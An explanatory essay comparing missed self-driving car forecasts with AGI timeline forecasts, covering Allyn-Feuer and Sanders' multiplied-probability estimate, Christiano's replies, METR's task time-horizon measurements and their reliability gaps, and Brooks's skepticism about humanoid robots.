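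How much to discount other AI forecasts depends on which self-driving product one counts. In mid-2016, the common target was the end of 2020, about four and a half years away. Waymo opened to the public in suburbs of Phoenix just before that date, but it took about eight years from mid-2016 until anyone could hail a driverless taxi in San Francisco. If another five-year forecast slipped by the same ratio as in San Francisco, it would take about nine years. Private cars that can drive themselves anywhere have not yet arrived, so the full delay for them is unknown.

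Driving may also be an unusual case. When Levermore scored the 2016 survey of AI researchers, lengthening all their predicted timelines by half made the forecasts less accurate.

### The driving record in a forecast for 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) made the most detailed use of the self-driving record in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043 at 0.4 percent, defining it as AI that can do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour, and that is already in wide use. They wrote the essay for a contest held by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. The contest's judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10 and 45 percent.

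Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI.

They used the driving record mainly in the first of ten steps, the invention of the necessary algorithms. "Compared to AGI, self-driving AI is child's play," they wrote. Insects and baby animals can cross unfamiliar ground without hitting things, and people have trained rats and goldfish to steer small vehicles. They argued that if companies could spend about $100 billion in a decade without producing a reliable driver, automating a job with little training data, such as summer camp counsellor, will be much harder.

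They also listed 31 forecasts about self-driving cars made between 1940 and 2023. They graded 27 as overoptimistic and four as undecided, though they conceded that some of the forecasts would pass if pilot taxi services counted.

Some of this evidence has since reversed. They wrote that Waymo had not reached human-level performance, but its cars have since had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas. They also treated Waymo's valuation of about $30 billion as a sign of pessimism, because nobody is better placed to judge self-driving than the companies and their investors. Waymo's valuation had more than quadrupled by February 2026, so by that standard the outlook has greatly improved.

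### What multiplying ten probabilities assumes

| Step needed by 2043 | Chance, if the other steps succeed |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| A way for AI to learn jobs faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% |
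| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by a pandemic | 90% |
| No derailment by a severe depression | 95% |

Multiplying the ten numbers gives 0.004, or 0.4 percent. The method is valid if every step is necessary and each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. The second condition is easy to break. Suppose two steps each have a 50 percent chance, but one breakthrough would achieve both. The chance of getting both is 50 percent, but someone who overlooked the connection would multiply and get 25 percent.

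Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admitted that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but replied that their numbers were properly conditional. For example, they assumed that a world close to transformative AGI would build chip factories far faster than we do today. Such a world is hard to imagine fully, though. An AI that had learned most human jobs might also find cheaper ways to make chips and robots, and they expected only limited help of that kind.

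Small changes to the individual estimates also compound. Their ten estimates have a geometric mean of about 58 percent. If each step had an 80 percent chance, the combined probability would be 11 percent, and at 90 percent it would be 35 percent.

The driving record has little effect on the paper's final estimate. If the algorithms were certain to arrive, the chance would rise from 0.4 to only 0.7 percent. If fast learning were certain as well, it would rise to 1.7 percent. The estimate is low mostly because of the cost of computing, the supply of chips and robots, and possible disruptions. Readers could therefore arrive at a much higher chance or a similarly low one, whether or not they accept the paper's claims about driverless cars.

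### Christiano's replies

In July 2023, just after losing his bets on robotaxis in ten cities, Paul Christiano considered what they implied for AI in general. He put the chance of AI as economically important as cheap simulations of any human expert by July 2033 at about 30 percent. That is 75 times the chance Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave for a deadline ten years later, though his definition, unlike theirs, does not require robots.

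He thought driving depended unusually heavily on never failing. Most driving is easy, and the most important part is avoiding mistakes in the rare moments when it is hard. In most other work, people can check and correct what they have done, as programmers do by writing tests and thinking about their code. A driver makes a long series of snap judgments and cannot take any of them back.

Christiano also doubted that driving was an easier problem than science or programming. He relied on Moravec's point that perception and movement are harder than they seem, because evolution has made them effortless for animals. For the same reason, the goldfish is poor evidence that driving is easy for a machine.

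He did accept part of the analogy. He thought that throughout machine learning, the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" was much larger than benchmarks suggest. But he also noticed that the people he knew who worked on self-driving cars had thought his forecast too high, while the AI researchers he most respected thought 30 percent by 2033 was too low. This is some evidence for faster progress, though insiders can be too optimistic, as Hinton was about AI replacing radiologists.

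Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's self-driving work, disagrees with Christiano about software. He told Patel that serious commercial code resembles driving because one mistake can expose the personal data of hundreds of millions of people. Tests help, but programmers can only test for problems they have thought of. Christiano's argument is stronger for a prototype or an internal tool than for a bank's payment system.

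Allyn-Feuer and Sanders attributed the slow progress in driving partly to the difficulty of getting practice. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, played 44 million games of chess in nine hours, but a car company has to run a fleet for years. Their own explanation gives a reason to expect faster progress in software. Programming is closer to chess in this respect, because a program can run thousands of automatic tests in a day.

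### How METR measures progress in software

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of how well they do such work. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take. An AI system attempts the same tasks. The system's 50 percent time horizon is the length of the tasks, measured in human working time, that METR expects it to complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures difficulty, not how long the AI can work alone. The AI usually finishes several times faster than a person.

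To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to the successes and failures. It can be written as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/T)ᵏ)

where t is the time a person needs, T is the 50 percent horizon and k measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The horizon shrinks quickly when the work has to be more reliable. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent success but only 25 minutes at 80 percent, according to *tdko's Shortform* (2025). Those figures imply a k of about 0.8, and the same curve gives a 99 percent horizon of about half a minute.

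That last number is only an illustration. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon, because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Even the 80 percent figure is not a separate measurement, as METR (2026) acknowledged, because a two-parameter curve cannot fit the top and bottom of the range independently.

### Growth since March 2025

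In March 2025 the best models had a 50 percent time horizon of about an hour, meaning they succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. They could not reliably do even the work of a remote executive assistant, according to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). By November 2026 public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

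At that pace, a gap like GPT-5's between 50 and 80 percent success closes in about nine months, and the gap between 50 and 99 percent closes in about two and a half years. Waymo's nearest equivalent, the distance its test cars drove between disengagements, doubled about every 13 months up to 2020. The two measures are not strictly comparable, but poor reliability delays a product much less when reliability improves this quickly.

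METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimates of the time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the doubling time while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and it always changed by less than 10 percent. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A tenfold increase in task length also adds more difficulty at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. The recent growth in time horizons has come in the harder range.

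Forecasters have struggled to keep up. In January 2026, when the best measured model had a horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, forecast 24 hours by the end of the year. A few weeks later a new model reached about 12 hours, though the margin of error ran from 5 to 66. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December. The horizon measured in November was 27 hours, much closer to her original forecast. The new tasks make the comparison imperfect, but she seems to have revised her forecast too far in response to one surprising result.

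### What happens on employees' own tasks

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and most jobs are messier. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's figures for real work inside the company. Without help, its agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks. They did well at checking training runs but failed at 75 percent of one kind of complex coding task.

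In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared such figures with the horizons expected from the same models' benchmark scores. At 80 percent success, the expected horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. By his numbers, OpenAI's real-work horizon was about 12 minutes. Critics objected that some of the tasks may have been impossible as set, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of this size. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tried six models on the group's own tasks, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

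The shortfall is largest on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, although the newest models had risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

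Repeated attempts only partly make up for an AI model's failures. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, according to METR, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Even with a perfect test to pick out the successful attempts, repetition could have raised its success rate to only about two-thirds, leaving a person to do the remaining tasks.

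Unlike a self-driving car, an AI agent can save a lot of work even if it fails half the time. A driver supervising a level 2 system has to watch the road for the whole trip, so the system saves no time. A programmer can leave an agent alone for hours and then check the result in a few minutes. AI has therefore spread through programming while still making many mistakes, much as Christiano's argument implied.

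Forecasts that AI will replace programmers have the same problem with definitions as forecasts about self-driving cars. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met its goal, set a year earlier, of building an "automated research intern" by that month. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company met that definition by its own measurements, but its agents still failed on more than half of the tasks of two to four hours, which would disappoint an employer who expected an "intern" to be reliable.

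### Humanoid robots as a second test

In January 2026 Rodney Brooks argued that the self-driving pattern was repeating with humanoid robots. One company's chief executive had said they would be in 10 percent of American homes by 2030, which would mean about 13 million robots. Brooks pointed out that no technology, including the mobile phone, had spread nearly that fast.

He listed twelve problems with such promises. The companies' plans for home robots all depended on remote human operators, which is closer to remote driving than to the advice Waymo's staff give. The robots ran for minutes on a battery, could not recharge themselves and needed help to get up after a fall. It was also unsafe to stand near them while they walked. An ordinary factory robot has a red button that cuts the power, but a balancing robot may fall on someone when its motors stop.

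Brooks has worked on humanoids since 1992, and his former company sold thousands of robots with humanlike upper bodies to factories. He used much the same sales pitch himself in a 1998 slide.

His list is already partly out of date. Its first complaint was that the robots had demonstrated no practical work, and humanoids have since handled parts in factory trials. The driving record would lead one to expect them in factories first, because the layout is known, staff can keep their distance and a dropped part does little harm. A factory limits the conditions a robot must handle, as an operational design domain does for a robotaxi. Success there is weak evidence that the robots would work in homes, where they would meet stairs, children and unfamiliar objects.

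Brooks forecasts that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. This will be hard to score because he gives no measure of "pathetic" and allows that dexterity may improve markedly and still deserve the word. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were more hopeful, giving cheap, capable robots a 60 percent chance by 2043 if AGI arrived first.

One difference between humanoid robots and the driverless cars of 2016 is that investors in humanoids have heard doubts from founders earlier than most investors in driverless cars did. By December 2025, several founders had told an industry meeting that expectations had gone too far, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article that Brooks quotes. One founder compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed hand-held computer.

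### Three properties of the work

The comparison with driving is most useful for tasks with the same properties that delayed driverless cars. The most important seem to be how much damage one failure can do, whether anyone can check the work before it takes effect, and whether the product needs official permits or a physical fleet.

| Task | Cost of one failure | Check before acting | Permits or fleet | Position in late 2026 |
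|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi | Injury or death | Almost none | Both | Works in set areas, years late |
| Reading medical scans | A missed disease | A doctor can review | Permits | Assists doctors |
| Ordinary programming | Usually a bug to fix | Tests and review | Neither | Widely used, with people checking |
| Proving theorems | Wasted time | A proof checker | Neither | Decades ahead of the 2016 forecasts |
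| Housework by robot | Breakage or injury | Rarely possible | Fleet | Not possible without help |

The pattern fits the five cases, but properties that fit are easy to find when the outcomes are already known. Two exceptions appear in the 2016 survey, where researchers were too optimistic about a robot that folds laundry and a program that plays Angry Birds. Failure at either does little harm, anyone can see whether the attempt worked, and neither needs a permit. The properties help explain how long it takes to turn an ability into a product, but not how long it takes to create the ability.

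The self-driving case can still help in judging forecasts whose deadlines have not passed. OpenAI expects to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Much of AI research is programming and small experiments, where failures do little harm and results come back quickly, so the missed driving forecasts are a poor reason to doubt that part of OpenAI's forecast. Choosing what to study is harder to check, because a bad choice may not become obvious for months. An unsupervised researcher would also have to make those choices well, and it is easier to justify discounting that part of the forecast as one would a driving forecast.
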